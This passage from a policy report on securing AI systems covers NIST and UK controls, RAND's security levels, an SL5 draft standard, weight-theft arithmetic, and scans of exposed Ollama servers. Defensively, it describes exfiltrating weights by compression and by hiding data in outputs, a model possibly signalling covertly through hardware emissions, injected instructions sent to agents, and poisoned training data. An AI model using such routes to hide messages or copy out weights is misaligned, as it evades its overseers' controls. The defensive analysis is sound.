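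5. Log the agent's requests, the documents it reads and its use of tools. An employee with a grudge already has a login, so the group may have no other way to catch one who misuses it.

Some security engineers would put patching fifth, and they would be right if the group could not take its servers off the internet. Once the servers are unreachable from outside, a flaw in them is harder to exploit and the group has more time to test an update. Checking the model's hash comes later because a swapped file is less likely than the other attacks, but the check is so quick that the group might as well do it in the first week. The group can address the security of the building and the firmware only by writing conditions into its contract with the company that owns the servers.

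### How a NIST overlay works

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is its general catalogue of controls. A companion document sorts the controls into low, moderate and high baselines, according to how much harm a failure would do. An overlay adapts a baseline to one kind of system. It can add, change or remove controls, set values that the catalogue leaves open, or explain how a control applies. NIST states that organisations don't have to use its AI overlays.

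The account management control, AC-2, shows how this works. In the general version, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-02 Account Management*, an organisation defines the types of account it allows and prohibits, assigns people to manage them, and specifies who may use each account and with what privileges. It also requires approval for new accounts, and creates, changes and removes accounts according to its own policy. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* also includes monitoring how people use the accounts. Each organisation fills in blanks in the text, such as who must approve a new account. The US Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Access Control (AC) Standard* (2025), for example, combines NIST's controls with the department's own values.

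NIST has not yet written an AI version of AC-2. AC-2 is in all three baselines, and for the January outline NIST assumed that organisations already had the moderate baseline in place. The closest entry is AC-6, least privilege, where NIST extends access rights from people to services, models, pipelines and AI agents, and expects that the permissions these need will change over the system's life. The right-hand column below illustrates how that guidance could apply to the hospital group's agent, though NIST has published nothing so specific.

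| AC-2 in its general form | AC-2 for the hospital group's agent |
|---|---|
| Define the types of account allowed and prohibited | Staff, administrator and agent accounts are allowed; accounts that several agents share are prohibited |
| Assign account managers | One named employee answers for the agent's account |
| Specify users and privileges | The agent may read the record of the patient in the request, and no others |
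| Require approval for new accounts | The head of medical records approves any new system that the agent connects to |
| Change and remove accounts under a policy | Staff review the agent's access when they change the model, and close the account when they retire the agent |
| Monitor use | Staff compare the records that the agent opened with the doctors' requests |

NIST's own AI text is much softer than this. Under it, organisations should "consider" giving services separate identities, so an inspector could hardly fail an organisation that considered it and decided against it. The outline has 11 worked examples. Six are controls that the moderate baseline lacks, such as a measure against data leaving the system, so those would add to an organisation's existing duties. But NIST did not reword the requirement in any of the 11. It added explanation to all of them and proposed a value for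 one of the blanks, the frequency of scanning.

The project is also running late. NIST (2025) released a concept paper on 14 August 2025 and hoped to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In the January outline, NIST moved the draft to between April and June 2026 and planned to release the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. The January outline was still the newest document on the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, when NIST last updated the page on 20 October 2026. That update gave the project its new name, in line with the executive order.

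The outline covers predictive AI, with examples from equipment maintenance and recruitment. The hospital group would need the volumes on generative AI and on agents, and NIST has published neither. For now, the group would have to adapt the general catalogue, as in the table.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

The overlays tell an organisation which controls to use, while NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes what the controls should achieve. It starts from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For example, one outcome is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware, and account management is one control that helps achieve it. The draft gives each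 outcome a priority level, a description of how AI affects it, and references to other guidance. A hospital board could use the priorities to decide where to spend money first, but its technicians would still have to choose the settings.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary draft, many of them about who should do what. In response, it proposed a list of roles that defines deployers as the people who put an AI system into use, check that it works with older systems and make sure that it complies with regulations. NIST acknowledged that attaching a role to every outcome could make the document needlessly complicated, since organisations divide up work differently. It also proposed a spreadsheet edition and a separate section on the supply chain. Three online sessions took place in April and May 2026, but no new draft had appeared by mid-November. At that point NIST's *Cyber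 SI Profile*, the renamed project's page, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

### ETSI, the UK code and CISA's guidance

Britain and Europe have finished documents on AI security. The UK Government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* dates from January 2025. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, followed that December from ETSI, a European standards organisation. The UK had submitted its code to ETSI as the basis for a standard, and DSIT (2025), the British technology ministry, promised to update the code to match the result. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, an earlier ETSI version from April 2025 had 13 principles across five phases, from design to end of life, which break down into 72 items that an organisation can track. The UK code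 also has 13 principles in five phases.

Both are most specific about who has to act. The UK code marks each principle as applying to developers, system operators or others. *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, equates system operators with deployers, which would make the hospital group a system operator. An organisation can have more than one role, so the group would probably also count as a developer if it trained the model further on its own data. The government adds that some of the provisions for developers are less applicable to open-source models.

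The code uses "shall" to mark requirements, but often doesn't specify how much an organisation must do. Under its first provision, reproduced in AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, an organisation's security training "shall include AI security content". An inspector could check whether the training covers AI, but would have to judge whether ten minutes of it was enough. The UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives practical examples and states that other solutions can also meet the provisions. This lets a small clinic and a large bank follow the code in different ways, but two inspectors could also reach different conclusions about the same clinic.

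CISA's guidance overlaps with both. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* lists two foundations for the ETSI standard: the UK code and the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which CISA produced with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. CISA also worked with the NSA and agencies from four other countries on *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which is for organisations that run models built by others. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are narrower. They specify the stages of handling an incident and link them to outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework, so a security team can fit them into its existing work. They leave more of the technical detail open because the agencies expect new solutions to keep changing how organisations carry out the practices.

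A rule-writer could borrow the division of duties from the UK code and the wording on accounts from AC-2, which inspectors of US government systems already know. Someone would still have to fill in the blanks by deciding how many days the hospital group has to close an account after an employee leaves, how long an agent's key may last, and how soon the group must install a patch after a serious flaw becomes public. The answers are partly guesses about what a hospital's IT staff can manage, and a deadline that suits a bank may be too short for those staff.

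## Security measures for developers of the most capable models

A frontier developer needs secure logins, patches and separate networks, as the hospital group does. It also needs protection against attackers who would not target a hospital, such as a foreign intelligence service that might spend years trying to steal the weights of a leading model. Lohn (2026), testifying to the commission that advises the US Congress on relations with China, said the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat cyber operations as one of many tools for acquiring American technology.

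### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, one for each of its categories of attacker. A system is at security level 3 (SL3), for example, if it can probably stop attackers in the third category. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor logins, least privilege, regular updates, access logs |
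| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; encryption keys in a key store; logs of all sensitive actions; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights; software that lets them use the weights but resists copying; approval by more than one person; an insider-threat programme |
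| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services, which can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; audited hardware; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; formal verification of key hardware; protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence |

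The levels also differ in how many independent layers of defence an attacker has to get through. RAND asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because the strongest attackers probably know of flaws that the defender doesn't know about. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a developer could meet it in full and still have its weights stolen by a single employee. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

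The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They differed over details of SL3 and, at the highest levels, over what security is possible. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. It describes the levels as information for security teams, not as a complete standard. A rule-writer could borrow from SL2 with some confidence, but requiring SL4 would mean siding with some experts against others.

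### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, is the most detailed attempt to specify the top level. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 whose technical group has about 100 members from AI companies, government and data centre operators. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, who do not necessarily endorse the whole draft. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

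Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The attacker spends years and up to $1 billion on the operation, using infrastructure and access that its state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider attacks on a developer whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. They expect such a developer to earn more from using its models internally than from selling access to them, so it is more plausible that the best models could stay on a network no customer can reach.

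The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, like NIST's planned AI guidance. It is much firmer than NIST's outline because it specifies many details that the outline leaves open.

The SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can cover several sites, including an office in another city, as long as every site meets the full standard and the links between them are encrypted. Each link runs through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

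This network contains the weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks. They hold the protected weights and every system that needs to read them, such as those for training and for answering requests. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and no network connection may join two enclaves directly. Staff test and cryptographically sign each program before it enters an enclave, and the chips reject unsigned code. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside, although many machine-learning researchers work this way. An AI model can still design and run experiments, but only on confined machines outside the enclave, where the experiments have no access to the weights.

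**Buildings.** All of this equipment sits in "Red Zones", which follow the US rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. A Red Zone has no windows unless a safety code requires them. Its entrances have two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind someone else, and it has radio shielding because electronic equipment gives off signals that can reveal what it is processing. Phones, other wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. The racks that process the protected weights need a second layer of shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues want this shielding to protect against spies, and also because an advanced model might be able to send covert messages by varying the emissions of its hardware.

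**Staff.** Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, depending on how close the person comes to the weights. All candidates fill in a disclosure form based on the US government's security clearance form, and the company also interviews those at the top two levels and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People at the higher levels accept restrictions on second jobs and, at the top level, on where they work after leaving. Only top-level staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people, at least one of them at the top level, must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

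**Supply chain.** The developer keeps a list of suppliers ranked by importance and makes them pass its security terms on to their own subcontractors. It inspects critical hardware for counterfeits and tampering, using X-rays among other methods, and tests a sample of its AI chips before accepting them. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same reasoning to all outside data, including training text and code, which stays in a physically separate area until it passes automated screening. Anything the screening flags remains in quarantine, and people review all or a sample of the quarantined material.

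### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during that step. When the AI chip starts up, it records which firmware it is running and signs that record with a key built in at the factory. The developer's systems check the signature, a process called attestation, and send the weights only if the chip and its firmware are genuine. The weights travel through the host computer in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts them in memory that the host can't read. It encrypts any results before returning them. Someone who has taken over the host should therefore see only encrypted data.

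Experts in RAND's study overwhelmingly agreed on two points, one of which was that confidential computing is the strategic next step for protecting model weights. It wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. RAND includes it at Security Level 4 (SL4) "when available".

Commercial chips now offer some of these features but fall short of SL5. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of the host's main processor, whereas SL5 requires the AI chip alone to control it. Chip makers also don't design these features to resist physical attacks, so they don't promise protection against someone who opens the machine.

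Another gap is what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. A model's calculation consists of many small operations, each with a valid signature. An attacker who controls the host could run these approved operations in an unapproved order that copies out the weights. The chip's firmware could defend against this by checking the whole sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, the developer could merge many operations into a few larger programs that engineers have checked. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the developer's software harder to build.

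*CloakLM* (2026) addresses the theft of model weights from chip memory, a risk that matters most on rented or shared hardware. Common software for running models stores the weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so an attacker who gains access to the memory can reassemble the model. The paper argues that confidential computing mostly protects data as it moves and does little for weights already in memory. It proposes breaking up the weights and shuffling their physical positions. This would make a stolen copy of the memory harder to use, but the system would still have to keep a record of the new positions, which attackers could target.

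Developers can't close these gaps quickly just by spending more, because chip makers have to build security features into the design before manufacturing starts. A developer that wants those features in 2028 has to negotiate for them years earlier.

### What a limit on outgoing data can do

A thief who reaches the weights over a network still has to send them out. Thiergart and colleagues propose that hardware limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. They do not set a figure, because the right limit depends on the model's size and the attackers the developer expects.

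Suppose the developer's newest model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. That is 8 trillion bits, and the time to copy them is:

time = number of bits ÷ bits per second

At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network, the copy takes about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second it takes 9.3 days, and at 1 megabit per second it takes 93 days.

Assuming one byte per weight favors the defender. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that ordinary compression must leave a model fast enough to use, whereas a thief can compress the weights much further and repair the damage afterwards with extra training. They compressed a 1.5-billion-weight model to 1.15 bits per weight. After retraining on about 0.01% as much text as the original developer had used, the model lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard test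 of general knowledge. The table applies the same compression ratio to the trillion-weight model.

| Limit on outgoing data | At one byte per weight | At 1.15 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 32 megabits per second | 2.9 days | 10 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 1.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days |

The right-hand column is an extrapolation, since the model in the experiment was several hundred times smaller. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models compress better. They suggest that 0.1 bits per weight may be possible for a model of 70 billion weights, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on a test of the model's answers. If that rate held for a model of a trillion weights, even the 1-megabit limit would give the developer only 28 hours.

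A public service that sends out a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs 32 megabits per second for its legitimate answers. The developer can't set the limit any lower without cutting off customers, but at that speed a thief could copy the uncompressed weights in 2.9 days, as the 32-megabit row shows.

This is the worst case, because it assumes the thief can use the whole connection. If the developer inspects outgoing traffic, the thief has to hide the weights inside normal-looking answers sent to accounts the thief controls. If hidden data can fill 1% of the traffic, copying the weights would take 289 days uncompressed or 42 days compressed. Brown and colleagues calculate the chance of finishing undetected as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection on a given day and T is the number of days. With a 1% daily chance of detection, the thief would succeed about 5% of the time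 without compression and 66% with it.

A public service therefore needs other measures alongside the limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that outgoing answers are ones the model would have produced, which leaves less room to hide data in them. It also recommends that servers send one message per request and that developers verify their users' identities. Brown and colleagues favour adding a hidden watermark to the weights as a cheap extra measure, which helps trace a stolen copy but doesn't prevent the theft.

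None of this brings a public service up to SL5, because the draft's network has no public connection. RAND did not believe in 2024 that existing products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The hypothetical developer could keep its unreleased weights in an enclave, but it would have to accept a greater risk of theft once it sold access to that model over the internet.

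**Internal research.** Researchers need far less outgoing data than the public does. At four bytes per token, a limit of 1 megabit per second allows 31,250 tokens a second. If each AI research agent wrote 50 tokens a second, 625 agents could send out everything they wrote. To fit more agents under the limit, Thiergart and colleagues would remove the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and send out only the results.

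The limit is much more awkward for work that produces large amounts of data. Researchers who study a model's internal calculations would have to do most of their analysis inside the enclave, with signed code. Training one model across several sites is harder still, because the sites must regularly exchange updates that can be about as large as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that staff might carry the updates between enclaves each day on encrypted disks. Carrying one terabyte a day would average 93 megabits per second, far above the limit, but today's training methods require much more frequent exchanges. Small models need a tighter limit or some other protection, because copying a model with 10 billion weights at 1 megabit per second would take only 22 hours.

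RAND reports a "heated debate" among experts about rate limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others said they didn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The figures above suggest that both could be right about different systems, because the limit looks strong for a large model that only internal researchers use but weak for a busy public service.

### What remains unsolved

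Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough, since it can use only the records that the law lets it see. Those records might show nothing suspicious about an applicant whom a foreign intelligence service has prepared for years. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its employees, and the task force has not settled how to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard.

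They also don't know whether any long-distance link can resist the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If it can't, large transfers between sites would have to go by disk, and a developer with data centres in several regions might have to train each model in just one of them.

Screening outside data has a more basic weakness. The draft requires developers to isolate data until it passes screening, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. A carefully poisoned document could pass the screening and enter the training data. They ask developers to pay for research on better detection but accept that it may not succeed.

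Chips that meet the standard also may not exist by 2028. The draft models the buildings on rooms that the government accredits, but the developer's own security chief would certify the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. Given how the Irish and British interviewees described auditors paid by companies, a rule-writer should probably not rely on self-certification.

### The objection that isolation slows research

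Under the SL5 draft, a researcher would leave their phone outside, work in a shielded room and wait for approval before running new code near the weights. They could not try out ideas from home. If a rival without these restrictions moved faster, the developer might end up protecting a model that was no longer among the best.

The experts RAND interviewed found measures of this kind the most controversial, and their estimates of the costs varied widely. They disagreed in particular about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND responds that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted access to the weights. Researchers can send requests and receive results through a restricted program, so the developer can sharply reduce direct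 access while most people continue to work with the model.

People carry research ideas in their heads, so protecting those ideas disrupts ordinary work more. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also proposes five levels of protection. The top two could involve isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. The central principle at every level is to divide knowledge so that few people see a complete idea, which hinders the open discussion that produces many research ideas. The paper leaves each organisation to decide which ideas are worth the disruption.

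The task force's plan avoids some of the cost by letting a developer build the rooms and order the chips now, then impose the restrictions only when a model is dangerous or valuable enough. The developer would still have to pay for expensive facilities that it might never need at that level of security. The restrictions would also slow the developer down when it had the most to gain from moving quickly, since the draft's main case is a company about to automate its own research.

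### What developers commit themselves to

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has dealt with this pressure through what it calls if-then commitments. Under its original policy, from September 2023, the company would introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft if a model passed a certain level of capability. Each set of protections was an "AI Safety Level", or ASL. Its 2025 policy required a model under the ASL-3 security standard to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. Those attackers roughly match the outside attackers in RAND's SL3 and don't include the foreign intelligence services in SL4 and SL5.

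Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind less careful rivals. GovAI lists a RAND security level among the affected protections.

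*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic recommends SL4 security for the industry, along with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's own models remain subject to the ASL-3 measures, which now have to cover insider threats. Mowshowitz welcomed these points but objected to the gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it requires of itself. If the recommendations describe what it would take to keep the world safe, then a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. Anthropic would presumably reply that no single company can make the world safe by protecting only its own weights.

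The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It has a separate section for industry-wide recommendations and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. It also provides for a safety roadmap and for risk reports with outside review. A regulator could learn more from these reports than from a promise if Anthropic publishes enough of the security details, but the policy allows redactions.

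Policies like this work mainly through reputation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains that a company would try hard to have its protections ready because falling short would be embarrassing. The commitments did not have to be unbreakable to have this effect. But a company can also avoid embarrassment by changing its policy, and Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months. A rule-writer can use such documents as evidence of what a developer considers feasible, but they are much less useful as a guarantee that the developer will still be doing the same thing next year.

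### Who should carry the burden

If one developer won't adopt SL4 alone, someone has to require other developers to match it or help pay for it. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, 30 November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that the U.S. government must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

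One practical reason for involving the state is that the attacker in the SL5 draft has a government's resources. Gekker and colleagues conclude that no single company can handle such threats. They want the government to share classified intelligence about attackers with developers, help vet staff, and invest in protections that no company could justify commercially. Thiergart and colleagues add that government contractors can get encryption devices certified to a higher standard than those on the open market, and that some can buy components through a programme of trusted chip suppliers.

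Other proposals leave the work with the company and have the state set requirements and check that they are met. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) takes nuclear facilities and biological laboratories as its models. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as federal supervisors do at large banks, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. This would address Anthropic's worry about competitors, at least within the United States, but it wouldn't give companies the intelligence or vetting powers they lack.

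Harjas (2026) goes further in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a forum post from 6 December, citing break-ins by security start-ups to argue that the US should not let its developers advance AI until they can withstand attacks by states. A lead over China, which American companies often cite to justify moving quickly, is worth little if China can steal the result. This is a serious reply to the complaint that security slows research, since a slower developer may keep an advantage that a faster one loses. The proposal is much less convincing as a timetable. If SL5 is out of reach until at least 2028 and some experts doubt that it is possible at all, the proposal amounts to a pause of unknown length that foreign developers would not have to observe.

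State involvement also has risks. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is foreign, and warns that weights will be much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. A government that vets a company's staff and places examiners in its buildings gains influence over it. If taxpayers pay for the enclaves, the developer's shareholders get part of the benefit.

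It seems most workable to divide security measures between the developer and the government according to what each can do. Only the developer can redesign its software so that few people have access to the weights, sign the code that runs near them and limit what leaves the enclave, and it should pay for these measures as a cost of building such models. Only the government can check an applicant against intelligence files or warn a company about an operation it has secretly learned of. RAND and the task force both doubt that a private company can stop a $1 billion state operation without such help. It would be fairer to hold the developer to measures within its control, starting with SL3, than to make it responsible for stopping such an operation alone, and to raise the requirement as better chips, government vetting and tested enclaves become available.

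## How far current practice falls short

Researchers can directly test whether AI servers require a login, because anyone on the internet can try to use them. They know less about organisations' security practices behind the login, and very little about how well frontier developers protect their model weights.

### Servers that answer without a login

In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 programs for running language models or building services around them. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 public services. Almost half (155,423) ran Ollama, a free inference server for open-weight models.

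A publicly reachable service may still require a login, so Hou and colleagues sent requests without logging in to a sample of each program's services. They wanted a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, which requires a sample of about 384 for a program with many services. The table shows the eight largest programs for which they report a rate.

| Program | Use | Public services | Sample | Answered without a login |
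|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs models | 155,423 | 384 | 80% |
| Open WebUI | Chat page, often used with Ollama | 37,242 | 381 | 0.5% |
| Jan | Chat program | 28,445 | 380 | 1.3% |
| NextChat | Chat program | 25,883 | 379 | 0.3% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Runs code from a browser | 24,531 | 379 | 14% |
| ComfyUI | Builds image and text workflows | 15,219 | 375 | 11% |
| Gradio | Makes web demonstrations | 9,729 | 370 | 16% |
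| vLLM | Runs models for many users at once | 6,077 | 362 | 2.8% |

Across the 13 programs that Hou and colleagues tested, about 133,000 of 312,000 services, or 43%, would have accepted requests without a login. This is a rough total, calculated by multiplying each program's rate by its number of services. The missing logins are largely a problem with one product, Ollama, which accounts for 94% of those 133,000 services. Without it, the rate falls to about 5%.

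About 57% of the sampled Ollama servers responded to requests to generate text, which implies that a stranger could use some 89,000 servers for free. Three-quarters listed their models, and 28% responded to a request to delete one. Oddly, only 2% responded to the much more harmless request for their version number, so the figures for individual functions deserve some caution.

The total of 320,102 also includes services that may have little to do with AI. Data analysts used Jupyter long before language models became popular, FastAPI is a general tool for building web services, and people often make Gradio demonstrations for public use. Some organisations also run more than one of the services. One web domain accounted for 6,206 of them, all running from two internet addresses. Hou and colleagues think this comes from automated hosting, though a machine set up to imitate many products would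 look similar.

They also found that nearly 130,000 services, over 40%, used plain HTTP, which does not encrypt traffic. Anyone who intercepted a connection could read the questions and answers.

Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, describes a later scan by the security company Intruder, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in May. Intruder searched public records of website certificates for names such as those beginning with "ai." or "llm.", and found about a million exposed services. It then sent "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 1,652 (about 31%) replied. One reply came from an assistant for health problems and another from an assistant connected to an organisation's cloud management systems. Intruder stopped there for ethical reasons.

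The figures from Marr, Cisco, and Hou and colleagues don't together establish a trend in either direction, because the three teams found their servers in different ways. Marr writes that the problem is growing, citing the 18% rate that Cisco found in September 2025, but the closest figure from Hou and colleagues, for April 2025, is 57%. Someone who has registered a name and a certificate for a server has probably taken more care than someone who has done neither, and over 210,000 of the services that Hou and colleagues counted had no valid domain name, which could explain much of the gap. Intruder sells a service that finds exposed systems, and Marr calls AI infrastructure worse than any other software the company has investigated, but gives no figures for the other software.

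These rates cover only servers that researchers could see from the internet. If the hospital group kept its four servers on a private network, scans would miss them. The share of all Ollama installations that strangers can use must therefore be lower than 80%, perhaps much lower.

Scanning for longer gives a better idea of how many exposed servers stay exposed. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 with the scanning company Censys, tracked exposed Ollama servers for 293 days and recorded 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. More than a third of them appeared only once. About 23,000, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for 76% of all sightings. An attacker who wants a free model to use every day therefore has far fewer servers to choose from than the total of 175,108.

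Of the hosts, 48% advertised that they could call tools. SentinelLABS treats this as a sign that operators are connecting models to other software, and rates open servers with tools as the most serious risk in its data. However, a host may advertise this ability even if nobody has connected it to a database or an email account.

### Who left the servers open

Sources disagree about whether Ollama servers are public by default or users expose them themselves. Hou and colleagues write that Ollama is public by default, as does Cyera's security advisory *Bleeding Llama* (2026). SentinelLABS says that Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on until someone changes a setting.

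Ollama's default address depends on how the operator installs it. Ollama's documentation gives the default as 127.0.0.1, which can be reached only from the same computer, so SentinelLABS is right about an ordinary installation. But many operators install server software with Docker, which packs a program and everything it needs into a container. Wiz, a cloud security company, explained in its description of an earlier Ollama flaw that the container version listens on every address.

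A container's ports, the numbered entry points for network traffic, are closed to the outside until the operator "publishes" them. An example command in Ollama's documentation publishes a port. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* warns that publishing is "insecure by default", because it opens the port to the outside world as well as to the machine running the container. An operator can restrict access to that machine by adding the local address to the command, but has to know to do so.

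Suppose a technician at the hospital group tries Ollama on a laptop, where nobody else can reach it, then runs the container version on a rented server with a public address. Unless a firewall blocks the port, anyone can reach the model, even though the technician never chose to make it public. On an ordinary installation, someone has to deliberately change the address Ollama listens on to expose it, so the operator is more to blame.

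Neither kind of installation asks for a password. Ollama's documentation explains how to expose the server on a network by changing the address, but it doesn't mention a login. An operator should still test a new server from outside, which takes about a minute. But Ollama's developers could have prevented most of these cases by making the program refuse connections from other machines until the operator sets a password. It is unclear how many of the exposed servers run in containers, so nobody can yet quantify each share of the blame.

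### Servers on home networks

Some of these servers belong to hobbyists, whom a rule for organisations would not cover. SentinelLABS classified the hosts in two ways, with different results. By type of network, 56% (about 98,000) were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. In a broader grouping, only 32% (about 56,000) were on telecom and residential networks, and another 32% were with the largest cloud companies.

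Both figures cover more than homes, since a small clinic may use the same broadband company as its patients. SentinelLABS could not classify 16% to 19% of the hosts. A reasonable guess is that a rule for organisations would miss at least a quarter of the exposed servers, and perhaps half. It would cover a larger share of the servers that matter most to an attacker, which are the ones that stay online, because those behave more like cloud services, while home machines tend to run models only occasionally.

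*Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found only one open Ollama server among 281.9 million devices at the edges of networks. Those devices are mainly routers, which seldom run language models, so the result is weak evidence about exposure in homes. Xie and colleagues warn against concluding that exposure is rare.

Services hosted in the cloud are easier to deal with, because a cloud company can identify the customer behind an open server and send a warning. Nobody can easily do that for a computer in someone's home. Hou and colleagues traced 88,257 services, over a quarter of their total, to Amazon alone.

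### Attacks on exposed servers

To see whether attackers take an interest, researchers set up decoys, which look like real servers but exist only to record what intruders do. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, from 2026, describes decoys that imitated Ollama and several programs for building agents or passing requests between models. Wiz recorded sustained attacks of three kinds:

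- Attackers exploited flaws in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to several companies' models, and installed software that mines cryptocurrency.
- They sent agents instructions to run a command that would contact the attackers' own machine, which told them whether the agent had obeyed. Here too, successful attacks ended with mining software.
- Once inside, they looked for the keys to paid AI services. Some hid their files under names that an administrator would expect to see on an AI server.

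The second kind matters to the hospital group because it shows that attackers are already trying injected instructions on the sort of software that runs its agent. However, the attackers Wiz saw sent their instructions directly, and a login that would have stopped many of them would not stop the doctored referral letter. Wiz adds that other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine one of the LiteLLM flaws with a flaw in Starlette, a separate piece of web software.

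Wiz does not give the number of attacks. Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* reports that a different set of decoys, run by the research firm GreyNoise, recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. One attacker with an automated program can produce thousands of sessions, and GreyNoise's experts described the activity as reconnaissance, so the figure is not a count of attempted thefts. It is also hard to tell from a single decoy whether an attacker chose it or was trying every address on the internet. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes addressing this by spreading decoys across several cloud companies and regions and comparing what each one receives.

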